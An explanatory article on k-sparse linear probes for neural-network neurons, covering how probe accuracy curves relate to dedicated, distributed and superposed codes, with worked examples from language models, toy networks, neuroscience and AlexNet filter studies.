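# How probe accuracy changes with the number of neurons allowed, and what this shows about distributed encoding

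## What a k-sparse probe measures and how to read its accuracy curve

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that detects some property of a neural network's input, such as whether a passage is in French, from the activity of at most k of the network's neurons. Researchers use such probes to study how networks store information. They train one probe on a single neuron, another on two, and so on up to hundreds, then plot each probe's accuracy on fresh examples against k. The shape of this accuracy curve suggests how the network stores the information, but the natural interpretations can be wrong. High accuracy with one neuron may mean that the network has a neuron just for French, while a gradual rise as k grows may mean that many neurons carry the information between them.

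The main source for the method is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which probed seven Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties of text.

### Neurons, features, probes and scores

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a small feed-forward network, the MLP. It multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function σ to each element of the result separately:

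a = σ(Wx + b)

A neuron is one element of a. The largest of the seven models, with 6.9 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons each. Some authors use the word more loosely. For example, the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single output dimension of any component as a neuron, which matters a good deal for sparsity.

A feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise. This definition is vague, and none satisfies the whole field. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards "whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron to", which they admitted was slightly circular. For probing, defining features by what people recognise is the practical choice, since somebody has to label the examples.

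Once the examples are labeled, the researcher records the neuron activations a for each one and fits a vector of weights w, with one weight per neuron, plus a constant c. The probe predicts that the feature is present when w·a + c is above zero. In a k-sparse probe, at most k of the weights are nonzero. A dense probe has no such limit, and its score is the ceiling for judging probes with smaller k. For features of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues first averaged each neuron's activation over the passage.

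Their main score is F1. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 passages, 100 of them French, and a probe gives these results:

| | Probe answers "French" | Probe answers "not French" |
|---|---|---|
| French | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Not French | 30 (false positives) | 870 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of "French" answers that are right, 90/120 = 0.75. Recall is the share of French passages that the probe identifies, 90/100 = 0.90. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82. The probe's accuracy is 96%, but a probe that always answered "not French" would have 90% accuracy and an F1 of zero.

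Precision and recall also give some indication of how the category a neuron responds to differs from the label. A neuron with high recall and low precision may respond to something broader than French, or to French and several unrelated things. A neuron with high precision and low recall may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

### Polysemanticity, distribution, superposition and composition

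Four ideas get tangled in talk about these curves. The simplest way to keep them apart is to ask what each one describes.

A polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated features, such as dice and poetry. A monosemantic, or dedicated, neuron fires when, and only when, one particular feature is present.

In a distributed representation, a network encodes a single feature along a direction in activation space that combines several neurons, from a handful to a large part of the layer.

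Superposition means that a layer as a whole represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for those features cannot all be at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues' condition for superposition is that WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. With n features in d dimensions, WᵀW is an n-by-n matrix of rank at most d, so the condition holds whenever n is larger than d. Their small trained networks showed superposition when features were rare enough. For example, five features formed the corners of a pentagon in a two-dimensional space.

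Neurons can be polysemantic and features can be distributed without superposition. For example, suppose two linear neurons store two features f and g as a₁ = f + g and a₂ = f − g. Both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed. A probe for f needs both neurons, since a₁ + a₂ = 2f. But there is no superposition, because the two features lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

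Superposition also doesn't imply that features are distributed across neurons. It does imply polysemanticity, because if a layer responds to far more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Other parts of the network already distinguish code from novels, so the double use causes little confusion. A 1-sparse probe trained only on Python files would find what looks like a perfect dedicated neuron, even though the layer is full of superposition.

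Composition is how the researcher's label relates to the features in the network. The label may be a union of simpler features, such as "athlete" (footballer, baseball player or hockey player), or an intersection, such as Gurnee and colleagues' example of "living female soccer player". If a network has one clean neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer, a probe for this last label will score badly at k=1 and well at k=3, even though each neuron has a single meaning.

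In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that people have long used "distributed" for both composition and superposition, and that the two compete for the same space, because features that combine freely leave little room for extra ones. Olah also warns about a problem with probes that applies at any k. In a code with a separate neuron for every coloured shape (red circle, red square, blue circle and so on), a linear probe can detect "red" by adding up all the red-shape neurons, but it would be odd to say that the code has a feature for red.

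### Why it matters that the coordinates are neurons

Sparsity depends on the choice of axes. In the toy case above, a 45-degree rotation turned a one-neuron feature into a two-neuron one. So a claim that a few coordinates suffice is interesting only if something makes those coordinates special.

The nonlinearity σ gives the network some reason to line features up with neurons. Because σ acts on each element separately, rotating the vector before applying σ gives a different result from rotating it afterwards, and features that share a neuron can interfere with each other when they pass through σ. Coordinates that the network has such a reason to use are called a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, has no privileged basis in principle. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*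 that one could rotate the residual stream, rotate all the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In a residual stream with d dimensions, a feature in a randomly chosen direction puts about 1/√d of its magnitude on each coordinate, which is under 2% when d is 4,096. Probe accuracy there may therefore rise slowly with k only because the axes are arbitrary.

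In practice the residual stream's coordinates are a little less arbitrary than this. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model reached extreme values. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that these outliers disappeared when a 12-million-parameter model was trained with plain gradient descent instead. The outliers are a side effect of training, and a few of them do not amount to a general tendency for features to align with individual coordinates.

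A privileged basis doesn't guarantee alignment either, though it makes alignment worth testing for. There is recent causal evidence that the neuron axes are good ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that could preserve its preference for "are" over "is" after a plural subject, with every other unit of the same kind fixed at its average value. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, even though that output is a linear map of the same neurons. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The main tests covered one grammatical phenomenon, so they don't settle how the model stores other things, such as French, but they do suggest that counting neurons is sensible.

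### How the k neurons are chosen

To build a k-sparse probe, the researcher scores every neuron in a layer, keeps the k highest-scoring ones, and fits a new classifier on those alone. The score that takes the least computation is the absolute difference between the neuron's average activation on positive examples and its average on negative ones. Other options are the mutual information between neuron and label, or the size of the neuron's weight in a dense probe with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. All of these scores are shortcuts that avoid searching through every subset of neurons. A layer of 16,384 neurons has about 10²⁹ different subsets of eight, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Gurnee and colleagues also used an exact method that can prove a subset optimal, but they had to restrict it to 50 preselected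 neurons and stop it after a minute, a limit it often reached at larger k.

Choosing neurons by mean difference affects the curve because it scores each neuron separately, so the top two may be near-copies that add little to each other. A neuron left out of the set may also be just as informative as one inside it. As a check, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes refitting with an L2 penalty, which shares weight among correlated neurons, and being suspicious if the new top neurons overlap with the old set by less than half.

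The type of classifier also affects accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared two kinds of probe on grammatical attributes in nine languages. In about half of their 156 test cases, one kind of probe did better with neurons in random or even reversed order than the other kind did with its own ranking. They also found that the neurons most useful to a probe are not always the ones the model uses. Ranking neurons by mean difference gave unremarkable probing results, but altering the neurons it selected changed the model's predictions more. Mean difference remains a standard way to rank neurons. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies it, after rescaling, to select one or five units from a learned dictionary.

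### Reading a measured curve

Gurnee and colleagues report the following F1 scores on held-out data. Each score is an average over features and Pythia models, using the best-scoring layer for each feature-model pair.

| Neurons allowed (k) | Random choice | Mean difference | L1-penalised probe | Exact search (time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
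| 3 | 0.663 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.899 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.902 |

The mean-difference curve starts at 0.832, which measures how well one neuron separates positive from negative examples in these datasets. This value is high, but it is an average that could come from some features near 1 and others not much above chance, so it doesn't describe a typical feature.

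The slope measures how much accuracy further neurons add to those already in the probe. With neurons picked by mean difference, going from one neuron to two adds 0.025, while going from seven to eight adds only 0.003. Some of this flattening must come from the way mean difference picks its neurons rather than from the information running out, because L1 selection starts lower, overtakes mean difference at k=3 and finishes 0.016 ahead.

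A plateau shows how many neurons are enough if it is near the dense probe's score. A curve that stops at eight neurons is too short to establish this. In other experiments, the same researchers raised k to 256 and beyond, and scores for some features kept rising.

The random column is probably the most instructive. Eight random neurons score 0.755, less than one well-chosen neuron, so some neurons carry much more of the information than others. But 0.755 is high for neurons picked at random. A classifier that answers "yes" to everything gets an F1 of 0.33 when a fifth of the examples are positive and 0.67 when half are, so those are better baselines than zero. Two details of the procedure probably raise the random scores too. The researchers trained probes only on the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest mean differences, so "random" appears to mean random among the promising ones, and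 taking the best of up to 32 layers favors lucky draws. Even so, traces of most features seem to turn up in many neurons at once, including features that also have one very good neuron.

### Two inferences from the curve

Researchers commonly take a high score at k=1 to mean that a feature has a dedicated neuron, and a score that climbs gradually with k to mean superposition. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) rely on both inferences in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They probed 12 language models for 58 features, with k from 1 to 64. Some of the models were mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Probes on a single neuron from the best expert often scored near the maximum, while probes on ordinary models started lower and caught up as k grew. They concluded that expert neurons are closer to monosemantic and that sparser routing reduces superposition.

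The data may well support that, but the comparison used different ranges of text. For each expert, the researchers kept only the tokens the router had sent there, so an expert's neuron had to distinguish the feature from a narrower range of text than a neuron in an ordinary model did. A neuron is dedicated if it fires for one feature and never for anything else, but a score at k=1 only covers the negative examples in the test set. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that looked thoroughly dedicated to French, yet still called dedication extremely difficult to prove.

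Gradual gains in accuracy don't by themselves establish superposition, because composition produces the same rise, as the soccer player example shows, and so does rotating the axes. Superposition also concerns how many features a layer holds in total, which a curve for one feature doesn't measure.

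## What accuracy curve each kind of code would produce

For a hypothetical layer whose code we know, we can work out the whole accuracy curve with a short calculation. Suppose half the passages in a test set are French and half are not. Within each half, a neuron's activation follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same standard deviation in both halves but a higher mean for French. The difference between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime").

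A probe on this neuron does best with its threshold halfway between the means. It misses a French passage when the activation falls more than d′/2 standard deviations below the French mean, and false alarms mirror the misses, so

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out below z. A neuron with d′ = 0 gives 0.5, the same as guessing. With equal halves and symmetric errors, precision, recall and F1 all come to the same number as accuracy.

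Now let the probe read k neurons with gaps d₁ to d_k, and suppose for the moment that they vary independently of one another among passages with the same label. If the probe gives neuron i the weight wᵢ, its weighted sum has a gap of Σwᵢdᵢ between the two halves and a standard deviation of √(Σwᵢ²). The ratio is largest when each weight is proportional to the neuron's own gap. Setting wᵢ = dᵢ gives

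d′ = Σdᵢ² / √(Σdᵢ²) = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²)

So the squared gaps add up. No nonlinear classifier could do better than a linear one here, because when the activations are normally distributed with equal spread, the log odds of "French" are a weighted sum of them.

A dedicated code might have one neuron with d′ = 4 and no other neuron that responds to French. Accuracy would then be Φ(2) = 0.977 at k=1 and stay there as k increases. A sixteen-neuron code might have sixteen neurons with d′ = 1 each. Accuracy would then rise from Φ(0.5) = 0.691 at k=1 to Φ(1) = 0.841 at k=4 and Φ(2) = 0.977 at k=16, and stay flat after that. Researchers usually read the first curve as "dedicated" and the second as "distributed", which is correct for these two codes.

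The sixteen-neuron curve starts to flatten well before k=16, though. The later neurons matter as much as the earlier ones, since each adds exactly 1 to d′². The first raises accuracy 19 points above chance and the last eight together add less than 6, only because Φ flattens near the top. Converting each accuracy back with d′ = 2Φ⁻¹(accuracy) and plotting d′² against k removes this effect. The sixteen-neuron code then gives a straight line up to a sharp corner at k=16.

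Averages over many features, like those in the table from Gurnee and colleagues, can hide both curve shapes. An even mix of features coded in these two ways would average 0.834 at k=1, although no feature in the mix would score close to that.

### Turning the axes

The two codes are the same code seen along different axes. Call the activations in the sixteen-neuron code a₁ to a₁₆, and define a new coordinate

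b₁ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₆)/4

The gap in b₁ between French and other passages is 16/4 = 4, and its variance is 16/16 = 1, so b₁ has d′ = 4. Each of the other fifteen coordinates adds eight of the neurons, subtracts the other eight and divides by 4, and they can be chosen so that all sixteen new axes are at right angles. The gaps cancel on each of those fifteen, so d′ = 0. Independent variation of equal size is the same in every direction, so the rotation doesn't change it. The result is the dedicated code, in which one coordinate has d′ = 4 and the other fifteen don't respond.

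An accuracy curve therefore describes a feature relative to a set of axes. The slow climb from 0.691 to 0.977 came from a layer that stored only one feature in sixteen dimensions, so it involved no superposition.

The same is true when the layer is full. Suppose it stores sixteen features, one along each b axis, each present in half the passages independently of the others. Every neuron now responds to all sixteen features, so the other fifteen add variation to what a probe for French reads from a single neuron, and its accuracy drops to about 0.59. A probe that reads all sixteen neurons can cancel the other features exactly and reach 0.977. Accuracy rises gradually from near chance to near perfect, and every neuron is polysemantic, but there is no superposition because sixteen features fit at right angles in sixteen dimensions.

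An even split also makes accuracy rise more slowly than any other split of the same total d′. If the sixteen axes pointed in random directions, the best of them would typically have a d′ of about 2, and a 1-sparse probe would score around 0.85. Arbitrary axes can therefore produce fairly high 1-sparse accuracy in a small layer, but not in a large one. If a layer of 16,384 neurons had one dedicated neuron with d′ = 4 and varied equally in all directions, then after a random rotation a probe on the best single coordinate would score only about 0.53.

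This makes random rotation a useful control. A researcher multiplies the activations by a random matrix, repeats the selection and probing, and compares the two curves. If the neurons do no better than the random directions, the shape of the curve reflects the choice of axes. Gurnee and colleagues ran this control for two-word phrases and found that individual neurons predicted them better than random directions did.

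### When neurons make the same mistakes

The calculation so far assumed that neurons vary independently. An artificial neuron always gives the same activation for the same input, so "noise" here means variation among passages with the same label. Neuroscientists use the word almost as loosely. In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, a review of how groups of brain cells carry information, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) count interference from unrelated activity as noise even if it is fully deterministic.

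Some of this variation will hit many neurons at once. An English passage full of French names, for example, might raise the activity of every neuron that responds to French. Suppose each pair of neurons has a correlation of ρ among passages with the same label, and each neuron has a gap of d. The sum of k neurons has a gap of kd. Its variance is k from the neurons individually plus k(k−1)ρ from the pairs, so

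d′² = k²d² / (k + k(k−1)ρ) = kd² / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, d′² is kd², as before, but for any positive ρ it cannot exceed d²/ρ, however many neurons the probe reads. For d = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this limit is 10, which caps accuracy at 0.943.

| Neurons read (k) | One neuron with d′ = 4 | Sixteen independent neurons with d′ = 1 | Many neurons with d′ = 1 and ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
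| 2 | 0.977 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.861 |
| 16 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.931 |
| Unlimited | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.943 |

Neuroscientists came across this formula while trying to explain why animals aren't better at telling stimuli apart. Single neurons often match the sensitivity of the whole animal, even though averaging over many neurons should remove most of the noise. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons during repeated presentations of a stimulus and found that their spike counts had an average correlation of only 0.12. Under the formula above, that correlation limits the d′ of a pool of any size to 2.9 times that of one neuron. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke show that the curve starts to bend at around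 1/ρ neurons. At ρ = 0.1 and d = 1, a hundred neurons give a d′² of about 9 and a thousand give about 10.

Correlation lowers accuracy here because all the neurons respond to French in the same direction, so shared variation looks like a change of language. It does no harm when two neurons respond in opposite directions. If two neurons have ρ = 0.1, and one rises by 1 for French while the other falls by 1, the probe subtracts one from the other. This cancels most of the shared variation, and d′² is 2/(1−ρ) = 2.22. If both neurons rose by 1, d′² would be 2/(1+ρ) = 1.82.

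Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, showed that correlations cap information only if they lie along the direction in which average activity changes with the stimulus. They expect this component to be very small and hidden by larger, harmless correlations, so measuring pairwise correlations is a poor way to find it. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a simple reason to expect it in the brain. The cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and inherits the errors in that input, which adding cortical neurons cannot average away. Something similar could easily happen in a language model. If an early layer forms an imperfect estimate of whether the text is French, all the later neurons that use that estimate will be wrong about the same passages.

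Correlation can also make a neuron useful when it carries no signal of its own. Suppose a neuron with d′ = 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with a neuron that does not respond to French. A probe that reads both can subtract much of the first neuron's variation, which raises accuracy from 0.691 to 0.798. Ranking neurons by mean difference would put the second neuron last, so an accuracy curve built on that ranking can level off before the probe includes all the helpful neurons.

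The best measurements of this kind of levelling-off come from mice. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice watching moving stripes. They measured how much information a linear decoder could extract about the direction of movement, using a quantity closely related to d′². This information grew more slowly as the population got larger. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which preserves each neuron's own responses but destroys the shared noise, the information grew linearly. The fraction of correct answers flattened in both cases, so the difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone. Extrapolating, they estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, a small share of the hundreds of thousands in the area, would hold 95% of the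 information about direction, even though most neurons carried some of it.

A plateau in probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe has found every neuron involved. In the shared-noise column of the table, d′² reaches 95% of its limit at k = 171, where accuracy is 0.938. The layer could hold thousands more neurons of the same quality, and the curve would still look nearly flat beyond that point.

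The shuffling test applies here unchanged. A researcher shuffles each neuron's activations among the French passages, does the same among the other passages, and retrains the probe. For sixteen neurons with ρ = 0.1, accuracy should rise from 0.897 to 0.977.

The shape of the bend is weaker evidence. Sixteen equal, independent neurons produce a corner in the plot of d′², while shared noise produces a smooth curve. Neurons of unequal quality would also produce a smooth curve, even without shared noise. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a kink in the log loss of their probes for two-word phrases and thought it plausible that the kink marks the true number of neurons in use, which may be right.

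### Copies

If ρ is 1, the formula gives d′² = d² for every k, so a layer with several identical neurons, each with d′ = 4, has the same curve as a layer with a single dedicated neuron. Near-copies produce almost the same curve. With five neurons at d′ = 4 and ρ = 0.95, accuracy rises from 0.977 at k=1 to 0.979 at k=5. A jump at k=1 therefore shows that one neuron is sufficient, but not whether it is the only one.

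Even fully independent duplicates are easy to miss on an ordinary plot. Going from one neuron with d′ = 4 to two independent ones cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, from 2.3% to 0.2%. But accuracy rises only from 0.977 to 0.998, which is barely visible on an axis that runs from 0.5 to 1.

To distinguish a dedicated code from one with copies, we can delete the best neuron from the list of candidates and run the search again. Accuracy falls to chance in the dedicated code but stays the same when there are copies. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeating this until no useful neurons remain, since a search for the smallest adequate set will skip neurons that are redundant on the probing data.

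Copies can also make accuracy level off before the probe has used all the informative neurons. Suppose a layer has eight identical neurons with d′ = 1.2 and sixteen independent ones with d′ = 1. Ranking by mean difference puts the eight copies first, so accuracy stays at 0.726 from k=1 to k=8. It then rises to 0.783 with the ninth neuron and reaches 0.982 with the twenty-fourth. Someone who stopped at k=8 would wrongly conclude that one mediocre neuron holds all the layer's information about the feature.

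### When a network should prefer one code to another

Because the curves often don't settle which code a network uses, it helps to know which codes training is likely to produce. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks. Each network compresses a vector x of n features into m dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it. The hidden vector is h = Wx and the reconstruction is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss multiplies each feature's squared error by that feature's importance.

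The smallest case, two features and one dimension, is simple enough to work through. Let each feature be present with probability p, independently of the other, with a random strength between 0 and 1 when present. The network has two sensible options:

- It can give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average for the other. The expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4, all of it on the neglected feature.
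- It can store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then recovers whichever feature is present. Errors occur only when both are present, which has probability p², and each feature then has an expected squared error of 1/6.

If the features are equally important, sharing has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. If one is ten times as important as the other, sharing has the lower loss only when p is below 0.16. The loss that sharing adds shrinks with p², while the loss it avoids shrinks with p, so rare features share a dimension, but an important feature gets its own unless both are quite rare. Elhage and colleagues found that the switch to sharing is abrupt, both in such calculations and in networks they trained. Gurnee and colleagues infer from the p² term that features that can never occur together should be especially well suited to sharing.

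A feature can have a whole dimension to itself without having its own neuron. The hidden vector in these networks has no privileged basis, so the feature may still lie across all the coordinates. When Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, many features in networks with ten features and five neurons lined up with individual neurons. As the features became rarer, neurons went from holding one feature to holding several, and some networks had both kinds of neuron.

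The weakness of this version, as they point out, is that the task doesn't require the extra ReLU, so training pushes the network to work around it. They therefore trained another network, with 100 features and 40 neurons, to compute absolute values, which does require the nonlinearity. When features were moderately rare, the neurons that held the most important features tended to represent only one feature each, while others represented several. Many of these mixed neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few secondary ones. A 1-sparse probe for the main feature of such a neuron would probably score very well, so superposition can produce a jump at k=1 as well as a gradual climb.

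Some recent theorems instead describe what the best possible network would do on data that actually come from a set of underlying variables. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) consider n such variables, which an unknown but invertible process turns into inputs. A network with m neurons in its final representation learns to predict labels through a linear readout. The labels depend on n′ independent combinations of the variables, and the outcome depends on whether m is at least n′.

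With enough neurons, every optimal network represents the variables linearly, as far as the readout can detect. But any invertible mixture of the variables is equally good, so the theorem alone doesn't predict dedicated neurons that each carry exactly one variable. To get those, Zhou and Klindt need extra conditions: m, n and n′ must be equal, the variables and activations must never be negative, and the network must use as little total squared activation as possible for a given variance.

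A small example makes the reason plausible. It has two independent variables with exponential distributions, both with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that copies one of them has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron that carries their sum, divided by √2 to keep the variance at 1, has a mean of √2 and an average squared activation of 1 + 2 = 3. Mixing therefore raises the average squared activation, or energy, and the network can't cancel the increase with negative weights because activations can't go below zero.

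Simulations supported this. With sparse, non-negative variables and a ReLU, the neurons slowly lined up with individual variables. Without the ReLU, the network still recovered the variables up to a linear mixture, but individual neurons still mixed variables together. Allowing negative variables substantially weakened the alignment, while moderate violations of several other assumptions did little harm.

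When the number of neurons m is below n′, the optimal representation is generally a nonlinear function of the variables. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear networks beat linear ones at two, four and six neurons but had no advantage at eight. This affects how to interpret a plateau in probe accuracy, because a dense linear probe's accuracy is an upper limit only for linear classifiers. If the code is nonlinear, the layer may contain information that the probe misses even when it reads every neuron.

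Something similar can happen when m is at least n′ but there are more variables than combinations (n > n′). If few variables are active at once and the combinations keep different sets of active variables distinct, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can recover all the variables. In Zhou and Klindt's tests, such a decoder recovered the variables' values almost perfectly, while ordinary linear regression explained only about n′/n of their variance.

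Sparse data lead to shared neurons in the toy networks and dedicated ones in the theorem because the two assume different capacities. The toy networks had more features than neurons, whereas the theorem requires equal numbers of each. Language models are surely closer to the toy networks in this respect. Gurnee and colleagues point out that GPT-3, which has about five million neurons, probably has information about more people than that. So it seems reasonable to expect some common and important features to have their own neurons and features in the long tail to share neurons, but neither theory is precise enough to predict where French or Python code would fall.

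The table sets out what each code predicts and how to separate it from codes with the same curve.

| Code | Predicted curve | Other codes with the same curve | Measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated neuron | Jump at k=1, then flat | Near-copies; a polysemantic neuron whose other features are missing from the test set | Delete the neuron and search again; record its activity on much broader text |
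| Several near-copies | Jump at k=1, then almost flat | One dedicated neuron | Delete the best neuron repeatedly and see whether accuracy holds |
| Features at right angles, but not along the neuron axes | Gradual rise to the dense probe's score | Superposition; a union or intersection of simpler features | Compare with randomly rotated activations; count features against dimensions |
| Superposition | Gradual rise, or a jump if one neuron dominates | Nearly all the others | Find more features than the layer has dimensions |
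| Union of simpler features | Gradual rise, one step per subtype | Superposition; rotated axes | Check whether the neurons fire on different positive examples |
| Intersection of simpler features | Low at k=1, high once the probe reads every part | Superposition; rotated axes | Probe for each simpler feature separately at k=1 |
| Many neurons with shared noise | Gradual rise that levels off early | A small number of independent neurons; a nonlinear code | Shuffle activations within each class; delete the chosen neurons and search again |

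## Visual concepts in image networks: the number of filters needed depends on the task

Researchers plotted recognition scores against the number of units in image networks years before large language models existed. These networks are now of historical interest only. The two main early studies both used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose fifth layer has just 256 filters. A filter computes the same weighted sum at every position in the image, so it outputs a small map of responses instead of a single number. Each response then passes through a ReLU, which favors aligning features with individual filters, just as it does with neurons.

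### Twenty object classes

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, asked whether AlexNet contains "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for neurons dedicated to something very specific, such as one's grandmother's face. Others had looked for such units by collecting the images that activate a filter most. Agrawal and colleagues objected that a filter whose top ten images are all cats may still respond weakly to most other cats. They therefore scored each filter by its average precision, which is high only if nearly all the cat images activate the filter more than other images do.

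They tested the filters on objects from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, which has 20 classes. For each object, they recorded the largest response of each of the 256 filters in the fifth layer, conv-5. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a nearly dedicated filter.

They then measured how many filters each class needs. For each class they trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the top k, for 17 values of k. They did the same for fc-7, the last layer before AlexNet's output, whose units are ordinary neurons. The table gives the number of units needed to reach 50% and 90% of the whole layer's score. "Fine-tuned" means that they had first trained the network further to detect these 20 classes.

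| Class | conv-5: half / 90% | fc-7: half / 90% | fc-7, fine-tuned: half / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 / 15 | 1 / 17 | 1 / 2 |
| Cat | 2 / 20 | 1 / 31 | 1 / 8 |
| Car | 3 / 30 | 1 / 32 | 1 / 2 |
| Bird | 15 / 80 | 1 / 40 | 1 / 11 |
| Sofa | 25 / 100 | 5 / 40 | 3 / 40 |
| Median of all 20 | 10 / 40 | 2 / 36 | 1 / 7.5 |

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that conv-5 has a few filters like grandmother cells but that most of its code is distributed. The fc-7 results could support either view, depending on the cut-off. After fine-tuning, one neuron was enough to reach half of the full score for 18 of the 20 classes, which looks like a layer of dedicated neurons. But most classes needed several neurons to reach 90% of the full score, and sofa needed 40.

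The halfway mark also favours common classes. A filter that responds at random has an average precision about equal to the share of positive examples. People are by far the most common objects in this dataset, so "person" starts closer to the mark than "sofa" does, which is probably part of why one filter was enough for "person".

Fine-tuning hardly changed conv-5, where the median number of filters needed for 90% went from 40 to 35, but in fc-7 the median fell from 36 neurons to 7.5. This makes sense, because fc-7 feeds directly into the class scores and the researchers' labels were now the same as the network's training targets. A concept seems more likely to get its own neuron when the network has to output that concept.

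### Classification and segmentation

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended the method to 1,189 concepts and two tasks. They used BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images labelled for scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. They mainly probed a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

In their classification task, the probe predicts whether a concept appears anywhere in the image. They averaged each filter's response over all positions and trained a logistic classifier on all the filters in the layer together, sampling images with and without the concept equally often. They then kept the F filters with the largest absolute weights and trained a new classifier on those alone. F, which plays the same role as k, ranged from 1 to 128.

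In the segmentation task, the probe has to mark the part of the image that shows the concept. Fong and Vedaldi counted a filter as "on" only at the 0.5% of positions across the dataset where it responded most strongly. The probe gives each filter a weight and marks each position where the weights of the "on" filters add up to more than zero. Its score is the area of overlap between the marked region and the true region, divided by the total area they cover. Here F ranged from 1 to 224. Only 682 concepts, none of them scenes or textures, had outlines to test against.

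In AlexNet's conv-5 layer, classification accuracy levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories, but by about 15 for scenes. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Materials therefore needed many more filters than scenes for classification to level off, yet were among the categories that needed the fewest for segmentation to peak. Since both results come from the same layer, saying that AlexNet uses eight filters for a material means little without naming the task.

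One likely reason the tasks differ so much is that a classifier can use anything that tends to appear alongside a concept, while a segmentation probe needs filters that respond at the right place. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights they had learned for different concepts, and the results fit this explanation. The concepts with weights most similar to those for "dog" included "cat" and "horse" in segmentation, but were "muzzle" and "paw" in classification. For "wheel", the most similar concepts in classification included "headlight", "road" and "license plate", so a classifier for wheels probably uses filters for the whole street scene.

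Agrawal and colleagues had already found that the position of a filter's response matters far more for detecting objects, which requires locating them, than for classifying images. When they kept only each conv-5 filter's largest response and discarded where it occurred, average precision fell from 47.6% to 25.4% for detection but only from 65.6% to 62.5% for classification.

The 0.5% rule probably affects the segmentation numbers too. The probe can mark a position only if at least one filter is on there, so eight filters can cover at most 4% of all positions in the dataset, and 128 filters at most 64%. A common colour covers much more area than a typical object part, so it would need many filters even if each responded only to that colour.

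### Why more filters sometimes did worse

For materials and parts, segmentation scores peaked and then fell as the number of filters, F, grew. A probe can give extra filters a weight of zero, so the best possible probe never gets worse as F grows. The fall must therefore come from how the probe was fitted rather than from the layer's code.

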